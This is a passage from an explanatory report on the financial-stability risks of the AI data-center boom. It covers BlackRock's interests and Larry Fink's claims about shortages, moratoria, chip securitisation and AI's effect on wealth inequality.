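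The BIS was more pessimistic in its annual report in June. Its general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, said that competition might already have led to overinvestment, according to 金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026). The BIS warned that a sudden fall in asset prices, set off by higher interest rates or an AI bust, could be as destructive as the 2008 financial crisis, 鲍 reported. It was also concerned about poorly disclosed deals in which borrowers might pledge the same asset to more than one lender, and about long data center leases that let the tenant leave early. *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) also covers the warning. This isn't quite a change of mind, because the January judgment was that of its three authors, not the institution.

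The IMF also became more concerned. In April it thought a slowdown in AI investment would have a "modest" effect on financial stability. By October it counted an AI-driven market correction among its three main risks, along with cyberattacks and a sharp rise in government bond yields. According to the Xinhua reporters 耿 and 刘 (2026) in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, the IMF said that none of these need threaten the system by itself, but that weaknesses in financial markets could turn them into a systemic problem.

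The IMF also tested the world's banks against a severe downturn. Banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier, although the sector as a whole would hold up. Vamvakidis and Wu don't say how much of the damage would come from AI.

The Bank of England's scenario is the most useful one published because it starts with AI. Its staff imagined investors losing faith in AI's profitability and American share prices falling by 45% over six quarters. In the scenario, credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments, rise by 3.5 percentage points, and British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. Wider credit spreads cause about half of the fall in GDP, and lower share prices cause about 36%. A 3.5-point rise in spreads would leave a borrower like the neocloud in the earlier example barely able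 to cover the payments on a new loan.

The Bank of England expected British banks to cope because they had already passed tests against worse conditions. But the scenario assumed that government debt markets kept working, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious otherwise. It also said the immediate danger was limited because there was still only a modest amount of AI debt, but warned that this amount was growing quickly. AI companies made up only 1% of a leading junk bond index at the end of 2025, but had accounted for 41% of new American junk bonds in 2026, excluding refinancing.

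In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that stress in one area was now more likely to spread. The Bank estimated that the hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the $4 trillion includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, many of which will never cost the companies more than they planned to spend, so the total isn't a forecast of losses.

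Rating agencies assess individual borrowers more than the system, but in February Moody's warned that data center leases might not reveal the full extent of a company's obligations. Quinn Emanuel cites Meta's guarantee to investors in its Hyperion data center, which could cost Meta up to $28 billion and for which it had recorded no liability. Guarantees also have limits, since TeraWulf's bonds are rated two notches below investment grade despite Google's support.

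### Could the financial system absorb the losses?

Recent events give some reason for calm. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value. Hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets.

The debts of the weaker companies are small by comparison. If every company that received money in the IMF's 14 circular deals defaulted on its share of the debt, lenders would lose $192 billion if they recovered 40%. If they recovered 20%, as some telecom bondholders did, they would lose $256 billion. Much AI debt runs for more than ten years, so lenders can't all demand their money back at once. And as long as computing is scarce, a rival would probably take over a bankrupt neocloud's machines and customers within months.

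Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise argued in November 2025 that AI companies' cash flows didn't cover their obligations and that their collateral was losing value. According to PREA, an association of pension investors in real estate, six months later he thought the wave of refinancing he had feared most had receded, but that was before lending dried up in September. David Penna of the law firm Davis Polk had expected tens of billions of dollars of construction loans to need replacing from 2026 onward. He thought the market for asset-backed bonds was too small to replace them and that doing so would require money from "every pension fund, every insurance investor", according to Davis Polk's *David Penna and Brian Hirsch discuss data center financing with 9fin*.

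Small losses on debt can also do more harm than large losses on shares. American subprime mortgages totalled about $1.3 trillion in 2007, when Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the trouble was likely to be contained. It spread, largely because banks had borrowed heavily for short periods and nobody knew which of them held the bad loans. AI lenders differ in that their funding is mostly longer-term, but special-purpose vehicles and circular deals again make it hard to see who would bear the losses. Stan reports that hedge funds' gross share positions and investors' margin loans together equal about 15% of advanced economies' GDP. Governments have less room to help than they did in 2008 because they owe more and pay higher interest.

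A repeat of 2008 still looks unlikely at late-2026 debt levels, but the risk rises each year that borrowing grows at this pace. A bad recession with several large bankruptcies seems more plausible, and the Bank of England's scenario is a reasonable guide to its scale.

Much depends on which company fails first. If it is Nscale or another neocloud with few machines running, rivals will probably take over its contracts, and Fink will have been right not to worry. But OpenAI's failure could itself be the shared shock, because it would leave Oracle with unwanted data centers, cost Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank much of their investment, and make lenders doubt every other lab's promises to pay for computing.

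## BlackRock's own stake in AI construction

If an AI company goes bankrupt, BlackRock's clients may lose billions of dollars. BlackRock itself earns most of its income from fees on the $15.5 trillion it invests for other people, and one or two failures would barely change those fees. A long slump in AI investment would hurt it much more. Since March, Fink has argued repeatedly against policies that he thinks would cause one.

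### Shares in the hyperscalers

BlackRock holds its largest AI investments as ordinary shares, mostly in index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, in proportion to market value, so a large part of the money invested in one now goes to a few technology companies. Fink said in May that BlackRock was among the three largest shareholders of almost every hyperscaler, according to the transcript of the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with BlackRock CEO Larry Fink*.

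Those shares belong to BlackRock's clients. The company's main S&P 500 fund charges 0.03% a year, or 30 cents on every $1,000. Suppose a neocloud worth $50 billion goes bankrupt, and BlackRock's clients own 6% of it through funds with that fee. The clients would lose $3 billion, and BlackRock would lose $900,000 a year in fees. The funds could not have sold early because an index fund normally keeps a company's shares until the company leaves the index.

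A general fall in share prices, however, would reduce BlackRock's fees. Fink (2026) reported in *Larry Fink's 2026 Annual Chairman's Letter to Investors* that new business increased the company's base fees, which it charges regardless of performance, by 9%, or $1.5 billion, in 2025. That implies BlackRock had been earning about $17 billion a year on the $11.6 trillion it managed at the start of the year, or $1.44 on every $1,000. At that rate, a crash that took $3 trillion off its clients' assets would reduce its fees by about $4.3 billion a year, or 18% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $24 billion.

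### Infrastructure funds and Aligned Data Centers

BlackRock earns far more per dollar from funds that buy whole data centers, power companies and pipelines. In October 2024, BlackRock bought Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), which runs such funds, for about $12.5 billion. GIP's latest main fund raised $25.2 billion, which Fink called the most that clients had ever put into a private infrastructure fund. The fund is not only for AI, but GIP has invested in data centers for years. It bought the data center company CyrusOne with the investment firm KKR in 2022.

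Infrastructure funds often charge 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.25%, the $25.2 billion would bring BlackRock $315 million a year, compared with less than $8 million if the same clients had bought its S&P 500 fund. Their managers usually also take about a fifth of the profits once clients have earned a minimum return.

BlackRock wants to raise a gross $400 billion for private markets, including infrastructure and private credit, by 2030. That total doesn't subtract money BlackRock returns to clients. At an average fee of 1%, $400 billion would bring in $4 billion a year. BlackRock hopes for more than $35 billion of revenue in 2030, with at least 30% of it from private markets and technology.

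BlackRock's most direct investment in AI is the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which it founded in 2024 with GIP, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI joined later. The partnership plans to invest up to $30 billion of its partners' and clients' money, and as much as $100 billion with borrowing. It made its first deal in October 2025, when it agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Fortune (2025) listed the Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek among the participants, and noted that the purchase would be one of the largest data center deals on record. The buyers expected to complete it in the first half of 2026, and in March of that year Fink still described it as an agreement.

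Borrowing makes the partnership much more sensitive to bankruptcies than an index fund. If the partnership owned $100 billion of data centers and owed $70 billion, a 15% fall in their value would wipe out half of the investors' $30 billion. Most of that loss would fall on clients and outside partners. BlackRock would lose any money of its own that it had put in and probably its share of the profits, and it would have trouble raising the next fund. But it would keep collecting most of its yearly fees, because clients commit their money to these funds for about a decade.

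The partnership could even benefit if a company outside it went bankrupt. A fund with cash could buy a failed neocloud's sites for much less than they cost to build, as the Singaporean buyer of Global Crossing did after the telecom bust.

### Private credit through HPS

HPS Investment Partners lends clients' money to companies. BlackRock bought it in July 2025 for about $12 billion of its own shares, and clients added nearly $20 billion to BlackRock's private credit funds that year, mostly through HPS. Fink told the Milken audience that debt would pay for much of the AI build-out and that private credit would provide a large part of that debt.

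Suppose HPS's clients lend a neocloud $1 billion, and it goes bankrupt and repays only $600 million. The clients lose $400 million, less any interest they have already received. If BlackRock's fee is 1%, it loses $4 million a year in fees on the missing money. But lenders with money to spare can also profit from a bankruptcy. Someone who buys the neocloud's loans at 50 cents on the dollar and gets back 60 cents makes 20%. Private credit funds can also lend to companies in Chapter 11, where the court usually lets new lenders get their money back before most of the old ones.

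BlackRock has benefited from other companies' failures before. In 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired it to manage about $30 billion of assets from the collapsed investment bank Bear Stearns.

Fink plays down the risk that clients will panic and want their money back. Michael Milken asked what share of BlackRock's assets clients could redeem quarterly, as they can in many private credit funds, and Fink answered that it was less than 1%. That could still be a large sum, since 1% of BlackRock's assets was nearly $150 billion at the time. The figure also doesn't measure how many AI loans those funds hold.

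BlackRock's shareholders have their own money at risk mainly through the roughly $24.5 billion the firm paid for GIP and HPS, which it bought expecting private markets to grow quickly. If investors lost interest in data centers for several years, the two businesses would be worth less, even if neither had made a bad investment.

### What Fink has argued since March

At the Milken conference, Fink described shortages of power, chips, memory and computing capacity, and called the situation "the opposite" of a bubble. He put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $50 billion to $75 billion and said BlackRock would announce that week that it was partnering with a hyperscaler to build one.

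Fink also described a breakfast a few years earlier with the head of one of the largest hyperscalers. He had looked at the company's accounts and asked why it owned so many data centers. He argued that they earned around 15% a year and were dragging down its return on equity, and that the company would do better to let outside investors own the buildings. By his account, the hyperscalers began raising debt and looking for partners after conversations like this one. He thinks partnerships suit the companies better than borrowing to own the buildings, which he considers a poor long-term solution.

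His advice is reasonable, because a company that earns 30% on its software lowers its average return by putting money into buildings that earn 15%. But it also moves data centers off the books of the industry's richest companies and into funds that pay fees to BlackRock. Fink said investors in these funds would get a lease of 15 to 20 years with a "triple-A company". Of the hyperscalers, only Microsoft has long had that rating, and some tenants can leave sooner, as Meta can leave its Hyperion data center after four years.

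Fink also predicted that every industry would have one, two or three winners and that many smaller firms would have to merge "or do something". This is a milder version of his March forecast and fits the loose reading better than the strict one.

By July Fink was more worried about electricity. He said on CNN that the United States had plenty of natural gas but needed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its grid, and he called the shortage of computing the country's biggest problem, according to IANS's *AI's biggest challenge is power, says BlackRock CEO* (2026).

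In October he also said that he was seeing a real shortage of capital for the first time in his 50-year career, according to 金融界's *贝莱德CEO：对数据中心的恐惧“基于错误信息”，要把 GPU 证券化做成15万亿美元市场* (2026). He blamed growing government borrowing, and said that the US national debt had risen from $8 trillion in 2000 to $40 trillion. The debt was actually less than $6 trillion in 2000, which strengthens his point. BlackRock itself was not short of capital, since clients had given it another $205 billion in the third quarter.

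In November Fink told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the United States alone had a gap of $7 trillion to $9 trillion in AI investment. 凤凰网's *贝莱德CEO警告：若加强AI监管，美国经济或陷衰退* (2026), which relays the interview, doesn't state what period the gap covers or how it was calculated. In May he had put the total American need at $10 trillion. If the two figures cover the same things, investors have so far provided only $1 trillion to $3 trillion of that $10 trillion.

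BlackRock would meet its whole $400 billion target if just 5% of an $8 trillion gap went through its private funds.

### Would a moratorium cause a recession?

Opposition to data centers grew during the year. In July, New York became the first state to halt large new ones, according to Benzinga's *BlackRock CEO Larry Fink Warned of an AI Power Crunch*. Governor Kathy Hochul put a one-year pause on environmental permits for new data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, citing utility bills and natural resources.

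On October 14, three weeks before the midterm elections, Fink told CNBC that with "a moratorium of some sort in this country, we will be in a recession" (Faridi, 2026, *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns That Halting AI Data Center Construction Could Trigger*). Stenlund (2026), in *Blackrock-vd:n*, reports that Fink based the claim on how much of America's growth now comes from AI investment. After the Democrats won the midterms, Fink extended the warning to tighter AI regulation in general, as 오 (2026) reported on November 19 in *블랙록 CEO "美, AI 규제 강화하면 경기 침체에 빠지게 될 것*. This time he told Nikkei only that the economy "could" fall into recession.

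The best-known figure in his favor comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Without it, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. But the figure includes software and equipment that have nothing to do with AI, and it doesn't subtract imports. When an American company buys a $40,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment rises by $40,000, but so do imports, and GDP hardly changes. Furman also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries and made up part of the difference.

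The industry's spending is $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Otto's figures quoted earlier. A rough calculation that allows for imports assumes that companies spend three-quarters of that in the United States and that half of the American part goes on imports. On those assumptions, $790 billion of spending adds about $296 billion to an American GDP of roughly $32 trillion. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the economy grows enough to add 2% to GDP.

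| AI spending in 2027 | Direct effect on US growth, in percentage points | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to $1.2 trillion | +0.5 | 2.5% |
| Stays at $790 billion | 0 | 2.0% |
| Falls by half | −0.5 | 1.5% |
| Stops completely | −0.9 | 1.1% |

On these assumptions, even a complete stop would not directly cause a recession. But if falling share prices cost American households $10 trillion and they cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, that would take about another 0.9% off GDP. Growth would then be close to zero, before counting construction workers who lost their jobs or suppliers who couldn't repay their loans. With these indirect effects, a sudden nationwide halt to all AI investment might well cause a recession.

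But a moratorium "of some sort" is unlikely to have that effect. An order like New York's stops new permits but lets builders finish the sites they have started and fill them with chips. Some of the blocked projects would move to Texas or Ohio. A national version would slow spending over a couple of years, giving the Federal Reserve time to cut interest rates. Fink has good reason to say that the economy depends on AI construction, but he has not shown that any pause would cause a recession. If the economy does depend that heavily on spending by a few companies, they could also hurt it by deciding on their own that they have built enough.

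Fink dismissed much of the public opposition as misinformation and said that golf courses use more water than data centers. Nationally, they do, by a wide margin, but that doesn't help a dry county with a new data center. Water is also only one of the complaints. 赵's *贝莱德CEO Larry Fink警告：AI基建已成美国经济支柱，暂停数据中心建设将触发衰退* puts higher utility costs first in a list that also includes environmental damage and secrecy about who is investing.

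### Turning chips into securities

Fink proposes to address the shortage of capital by turning AI chips into securities, as banks do with car loans and mortgages. He helped create the market for mortgage-backed securities at the investment bank First Boston in the 1980s. In 1986, his department there lost about $100 million when interest rates fell unexpectedly.

The process starts with loans to companies that buy chips. A special-purpose vehicle buys, say, $10 billion of these loans and pays for them by selling $7 billion of senior bonds, $2 billion of middle bonds and $1 billion of junior bonds. As borrowers repay, the senior bondholders get their money first. If the loans lose $1.5 billion, the junior bonds become worthless and the middle bonds lose a quarter of their value, but the senior bonds lose nothing. Cautious investors such as insurers can therefore accept a low interest rate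 on the senior bonds, and AI companies get cheaper loans than they could get on their own. Fink told Nikkei that he wanted this kind of financing for startups and medium-sized companies, which currently find it hardest to borrow.

The method works well for car loans because a hundred thousand drivers rarely lose their jobs in the same month. A pool of chip loans might have ten borrowers, all renting similar machines to the same few customers. If half the borrowers defaulted in a glut and selling the chips recovered only 20% of their debt, the pool would lose $4 billion, and even the senior bonds would lose 14%. American mortgage securities failed in a similar way in 2007 and 2008, when house prices fell across the country at once and investors learned that the highest-rated bonds were not safe.

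Chips also lose their value much faster than houses. Basar (2026) reports in *BlackRock Sees ‘Large Opportunity’ in Developing Compute Market* that Fink said the compute market could follow the growth of mortgage-backed securities, and 金融界 puts the size of the market he wants at $15 trillion. That figure may just be the size of the mortgage market he was using as a comparison, and it would be hard to believe as a forecast. If chips lose their value evenly over six years, all the chips in use are worth about three times what companies buy in a year. Backing $15 trillion of bonds would then take at least $5 trillion of new chips every year. Analysts cited by 赵 think all AI capital spending through 2030 may total more than $5 trillion.

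Fink's other idea, a market in computing futures, seems more useful. A futures contract sets the price today for something to be delivered later, so a neocloud could lock in its rents before borrowing against them. The neocloud in the earlier example, which could not cover its loan payments after rents fell 20%, would have been protected from that fall for as long as the contracts lasted.

BlackRock would have plenty to gain from both markets. It could put the bonds into its funds and charge fees on them, and it sells Aladdin, software that investors use to measure the risks of such holdings.

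### How much to discount what he says

One objection to Fink's advocacy is that BlackRock and its clients can profit from AI construction while other people pay for it, such as through higher utility bills if Hochul's fears prove right. BlackRock also has an interest in power companies. GIP and a Canadian pension fund agreed to buy Allete, the parent of the utility Minnesota Power, for $6.2 billion. In 2025, an administrative law judge recommended that the state reject the deal, partly because the buyers would seek higher profits than ordinary shareholders, but state regulators approved it after the buyers made concessions.

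Fink replies that electricity prices rise when supply is scarce, so the country should build more of every kind of power, especially solar because it is quick to install. This may be true in the long run, but it leaves open who pays for the new lines and power stations until then. On the broader charge, he points out that more than half of the money BlackRock manages is for retirement, so many of the people who gain are ordinary savers. In the annual letter, he conceded that his belief in long-term investing was "obviously shaped by my job", but said it also came from decades of experience and from watching his parents save.

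Fink's interest is a good reason to discount claims that rest mainly on his word and would bring BlackRock business if people believed them. These include the $7 trillion to $9 trillion gap and the idea that hyperscalers should stop owning their data centers. His interest is a weaker reason to doubt that computing is scarce. Amazon and Microsoft have reported the same shortage, although they also want investors to approve of their spending. CoreWeave's customers have been paying higher rents. BlackRock is also not always positive about the market. It lowered its view of American shares the day before Fink's CNBC interview, according to a headline beside 赵's article.

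According to another headline beside the same article, from October 6, OpenAI was discussing a $30 billion funding round with BlackRock and a fund from the United Arab Emirates. If BlackRock's clients take part, they could lose billions of dollars if OpenAI goes bankrupt, which would damage the rest of the industry more than any other AI company's bankruptcy.

Fink's prediction of bankruptcies was partly against his interest, because he was asking pension funds and insurers to pay for data centers, and a warning about failures might put some of them off. That makes it a little more believable than his usual optimism. But he lost very little by making it. Admitting that a couple of companies will fail makes a forecaster sound more trustworthy when he says the rest will prosper, and a couple of failures would cost BlackRock almost nothing. Saying that there would be only one or two was much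 more in his interest.

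## Does AI widen the wealth gap?

In his annual letter of March 23, 2026, Fink was concerned with who owns the AI companies that succeed. He claimed that new technologies create enormous value, much of which goes to the companies that build and deploy them and to those companies' owners. He added that the economy increasingly rewards size, citing Walmart, which reached its highest-ever valuation two weeks after the department store chain Saks went bankrupt. AI may strengthen this tendency, because using it on a large scale takes data, infrastructure and capital. About 40% of Americans have no money in the capital markets. If all of this is right, AI will make the owners of a few big companies much richer, and most other people will get little of the gain.

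Fink wrote that AI "could widen wealth inequality if ownership does not broaden alongside it", and his remedies are mostly ways to get more people investing. He saw nothing inherently wrong with leading companies pulling ahead.

Fink also treated wealth and jobs as separate questions. He called jobs "an enormously important question" and said nobody knew what AI would do to them. The Fortune headline, *Billionaire Larry Fink says you’re wrong* (Bove, 2026), suggests instead that he dismissed job losses as a lesser problem.

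### The 15-times figure

Fink's main evidence is a comparison of shares with pay. He says that money put into American shares in 1989 is now worth over 15 times as much as it would be if it had only kept pace with the median wage. In an endnote to the letter, he explains that the calculation runs from the first quarter of 1989 to the third quarter of 2025. Over that time, $1,000 invested in the S&P 500, with dividends reinvested, grew to just over $18,000 after inflation. Median weekly pay rose about 16%, from $323 to $376 in 1982–84 dollars. Dividing 18 by 1.16 gives about 15.5.

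The figure is correct. The total-return version of the S&P 500, which assumes reinvested dividends, rose from about 309 at the end of March 1989 to about 14,827 at the end of September 2025, or 48-fold. Over the same period, the median weekly pay of full-time workers, before adjusting for inflation, rose from about $393 to $1,214, or 3.1-fold. The ratio is again about 15.5. Adjusting for inflation would not change it, because both growth figures would shrink by the same factor.

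The choices behind the calculation make a large difference, though.

| Comparison, to September 2025 | Growth of shares | Growth of median pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 1989, dividends reinvested | 48-fold | 3.1-fold | 15.5 |
| From March 1989, dividends spent | 23-fold | 3.1-fold | 7.3 |
| From March 2000, dividends reinvested | 7.2-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.4 |

March 2000 was close to the peak of the internet boom, so starting there makes the results look worse, and the period is also 11 years shorter. But someone who thinks AI shares are overpriced in 2026 might consider it the more relevant comparison.

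The bigger problem is that Fink compares a sum of money with a rate of pay. The investor puts in $1,000 once, spends none of it for 36 years and ends up with about $48,000 in 2025 money. A worker on median pay is paid every week and earns roughly $2 million in 2025 money, before tax, over the same period, but spends most of it. Fink's ratio doesn't measure either person's wealth, which depends on how much they started with and how much they saved. It also leaves out taxes and fund fees. It does show that someone who could only work for a living missed out on a very good investment.

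Most of the period also came before the AI boom, so the figure is evidence about earlier technologies. Fink is extrapolating when he says AI may repeat the pattern.

### Who owns the shares

Fink's argument that a rising stock market widens the wealth gap depends on stock ownership being concentrated, which it is. The richest tenth of American households own 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026). The poorer half own 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*.

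In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1% held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds, and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* and its companion series. If that $49.2 trillion was 88% of the total, all households held about $56 trillion. A 20% rise in share prices would add $11.2 trillion, which the table divides among roughly 134 million households.

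| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of the gain | Total gain | Average gain per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth | 88% | $9.8 trillion | $734,000 |
| Next 40% | 10.9% | $1.2 trillion | $23,000 |
| Poorest half | 1.1% | $0.12 trillion | $1,800 |

The average household in the richest tenth gains 400 times as much as the average household in the poorest half. Counting workplace retirement accounts would show the gains spread more widely, though mostly among households between these two groups.

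The value of the shares and funds held by the top 1% rose by 22%, or $5 trillion, in the six months to September 2025, although some of that increase may have come from new purchases.

Even so, the distribution of wealth changes slowly. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), the top 1% held 31.7% of American household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, almost as much as the bottom 90% combined. A 20% rise in stock prices would lift the top 1%'s share to just under 33%. The latest estimate as of November 2026 was 32.5%, the highest since the data began in 1989, while the bottom half held 2.3%, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026).

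The Federal Reserve's survey of thousands of families, conducted every three years, gives a less dramatic picture. Its staff described wealth inequality as "little changed" between 2022 and 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) objects that the median net worth of the poorest quarter fell by 56%. These claims can both be true, because that group's median was only about $3,500 in 2022. Losing more than half of it seriously hurts those families but hardly changes their share of the nation's wealth.

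The survey also excludes the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list by design, whereas the quarterly figures include them. This matters because wealth has grown fastest at the very top. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68%. However, the quarterly figures are partly estimates, since the Federal Reserve has to infer who owns what between surveys. The record is probably real, but a change of a few tenths of a point shouldn't carry much weight.

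The survey does support Fink on stock ownership, which has narrowed slightly. Between 2022 and 2025, the proportion of families with any stocks, including those in funds and retirement accounts, fell from 58% to 56%, and the proportion owning stocks directly fell from 21% to 19% (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Among direct owners, the median holding was $30,000 and the average was $524,300, so a small number of very large portfolios contain most of the money.

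### Two routes from AI to inequality

AI could widen the gap by shifting income from workers to owners, or by giving some owners much better returns than others.

The labor share is the part of national income that employees receive as wages and benefits. If w is average pay per hour, L is the total number of hours worked and Y is national income, then

labor share = (w × L) ÷ Y = w ÷ (Y ÷ L).

Y ÷ L is income per hour of work, which is roughly productivity. The labor share therefore falls whenever productivity grows faster than pay. If the labor share starts at 50%, and productivity rises by 2.1% while pay after inflation rises by 1%, the share drops to about 49.5%. Workers are still better off, but they have received less than half of the extra income.

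Suppose an accounting firm has annual revenue of $100 million, pays its staff $60 million, spends $20 million on rent and other things, and makes a profit of $20 million. It then uses AI to replace $15 million of staff work for $3 million. Pay falls to 45% of revenue, and profit rises to $32 million. But if its rivals do the same and they compete for clients, fees may fall until the firm's profit is back to $20 million. Revenue is then $88 million, and pay is 51% of it. The staff lose $15 million a year in either case, but the $12 million gain goes to the clients instead of the owners.

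So automation can hurt the workers it replaces without making their employers richer. Fink's argument holds only if the owners of some company, whether the employer or its AI supplier, keep much of the saving.

Unequal returns can widen the wealth gap even if the labor share stays the same. Suppose one household has $1 million in shares that return 9% a year, and another has $100,000 in a savings account that pays 3%. After 20 years the first has $5.6 million and the second has $181,000, so the gap has grown from tenfold to 31-fold.

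For most of the boom, ordinary savers could invest in OpenAI or Anthropic only indirectly, through shares in companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Founders, employees and venture capital funds acquired their stakes much earlier and at lower prices. Osmonbekov's figures are consistent with this, although many of the top 0.1% made their money in other ways.

Fink doesn't discuss one limit to this route. Share prices already include the profits investors expect, so someone who buys today will earn an unusually high return only if AI turns out to be more profitable than the market thinks. If investors have overestimated those profits, new buyers will do worse than people with savings accounts. The owners who have already gained are mainly those who bought before the boom.

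### What has happened to pay and income

American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' December article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. That put 2026 on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. One percent of national income is about $320 billion, or $2,000 a year for each employee.

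AI cannot explain most of the decline. The same measure was about 58% in 1970, and most of the fall since then happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Economists have blamed the earlier decline on older kinds of automation, competition from imports, weaker unions and the growing market power of large companies, but disagree about how much each contributed.

Shareholders receive only part of the half of gross domestic income that doesn't go to employees. The rest includes the earnings of the self-employed, rent, interest, some taxes, and depreciation. AI chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, so heavy spending on them adds to depreciation and can lower the labor share without making anyone richer. The effect is small so far. By the earlier estimate, the machines and buildings that four hyperscalers bought in 2026 lose about $92 billion of value a year. Subtracting that from gross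 domestic income would raise the labor share only from 49.6% to about 49.7%.

The productivity figures show little sign that AI has begun replacing workers throughout the economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That was at the low end of the range for the previous two years. If AI were doing a large and growing part of people's work, productivity should be growing faster. The fall in the labor share looks more like the continuation of an old trend, perhaps made larger by the profits of AI suppliers.

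Family incomes became a little more equal between the 2022 and 2025 surveys. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median income rose by 7% after inflation, while average income fell by 6% because incomes at the top declined. But each survey covers income from the previous year, and 2021 was an exceptional year for selling shares at a profit. Some of the decline at the top is probably just the absence of those profits.

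Median net worth rose by only 2% to $215,900, while the average rose by 7% to $1,241,500, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). Among the lowest-earning fifth of families, median net worth fell by 6%. A family can therefore have a higher income than three years ago and still be further behind in wealth, which is the situation Fink describes.

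The clearest effect of AI so far is on share prices. Innes McFee, the chief executive of Oxford Economics, told Fortune that AI had raised American wealth by 7%, with nearly all of the gain going to high-earning households (Bove). With household wealth at about $172 trillion, that gain is about $12 trillion, slightly more than the whole gain in the 20% example. The estimate depends on a guess about what shares would be worth without AI, so it could easily be off by several trillion dollars. But shares did rise, and they added $10.7 trillion to household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (Megaw, 2026).

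### What economic models predict

Most economic models predict that AI will favor capital over labor, but the size of the predicted effect varies. It depends heavily on what share of work economists assume AI can do.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, assumes that within ten years companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks, and that AI will cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. On these assumptions, AI has little effect on wage inequality but still widens the gap between income from capital and income from labor. The 4.6% figure relies partly on computer vision research from before the current generation of AI agents, and it now looks much too low. A higher figure would mean larger productivity gains and probably a larger shift toward capital.

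*AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), by the IMF economists Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli, models an economy in which different workers do different tasks and companies choose how much AI to adopt. Earlier machines mostly replaced low- and middle-wage workers, but AI can also do the work of well-paid professionals, so wage inequality may fall. Wealth inequality still rises in the model, because the same professionals own shares and benefit from higher returns on capital. Companies also adopt more AI when it replaces highly paid workers, which increases both effects.

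*We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by Pascual Restrepo of Yale, considers the extreme case in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. They need not fall below today's level, but the economy grows with the supply of computing while the supply of human workers doesn't. Workers' share of income therefore shrinks toward zero, and almost all income eventually goes to whoever owns the computers.

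*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that AI could concentrate wealth by replacing workers. At present, adding machines eventually lowers the return on them, because each new truck needs a driver and drivers become scarce and expensive, which protects workers. If AI and robots could also do the driving, owners could keep reinvesting without that limit, and whoever saved the most would own a growing share of everything. The argument is sound if machines can replace people almost completely. It is much weaker if some important work still requires humans, or if people prefer to pay a human for it. Governments could also tax the owners.

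These long-run models support Fink's warning more strongly than his letter does, because he relied on the past, while they explain why AI might be worse. But none of them can predict when the extreme case will arrive. McFee thinks AI will probably keep widening the wealth gap until at least 2035, though it could eventually make wealth more equal. Modeling by the accounting firm PwC, which Bove also cites, suggests that AI could raise wages and employment in lower-paid industries such as farming and manufacturing, and so reduce inequality in countries that depend on them.

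### Reasons the gap might not widen

There is good evidence that AI can help weaker workers catch up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by an average of 15%. New and less skilled agents improved the most, while the best agents hardly improved.

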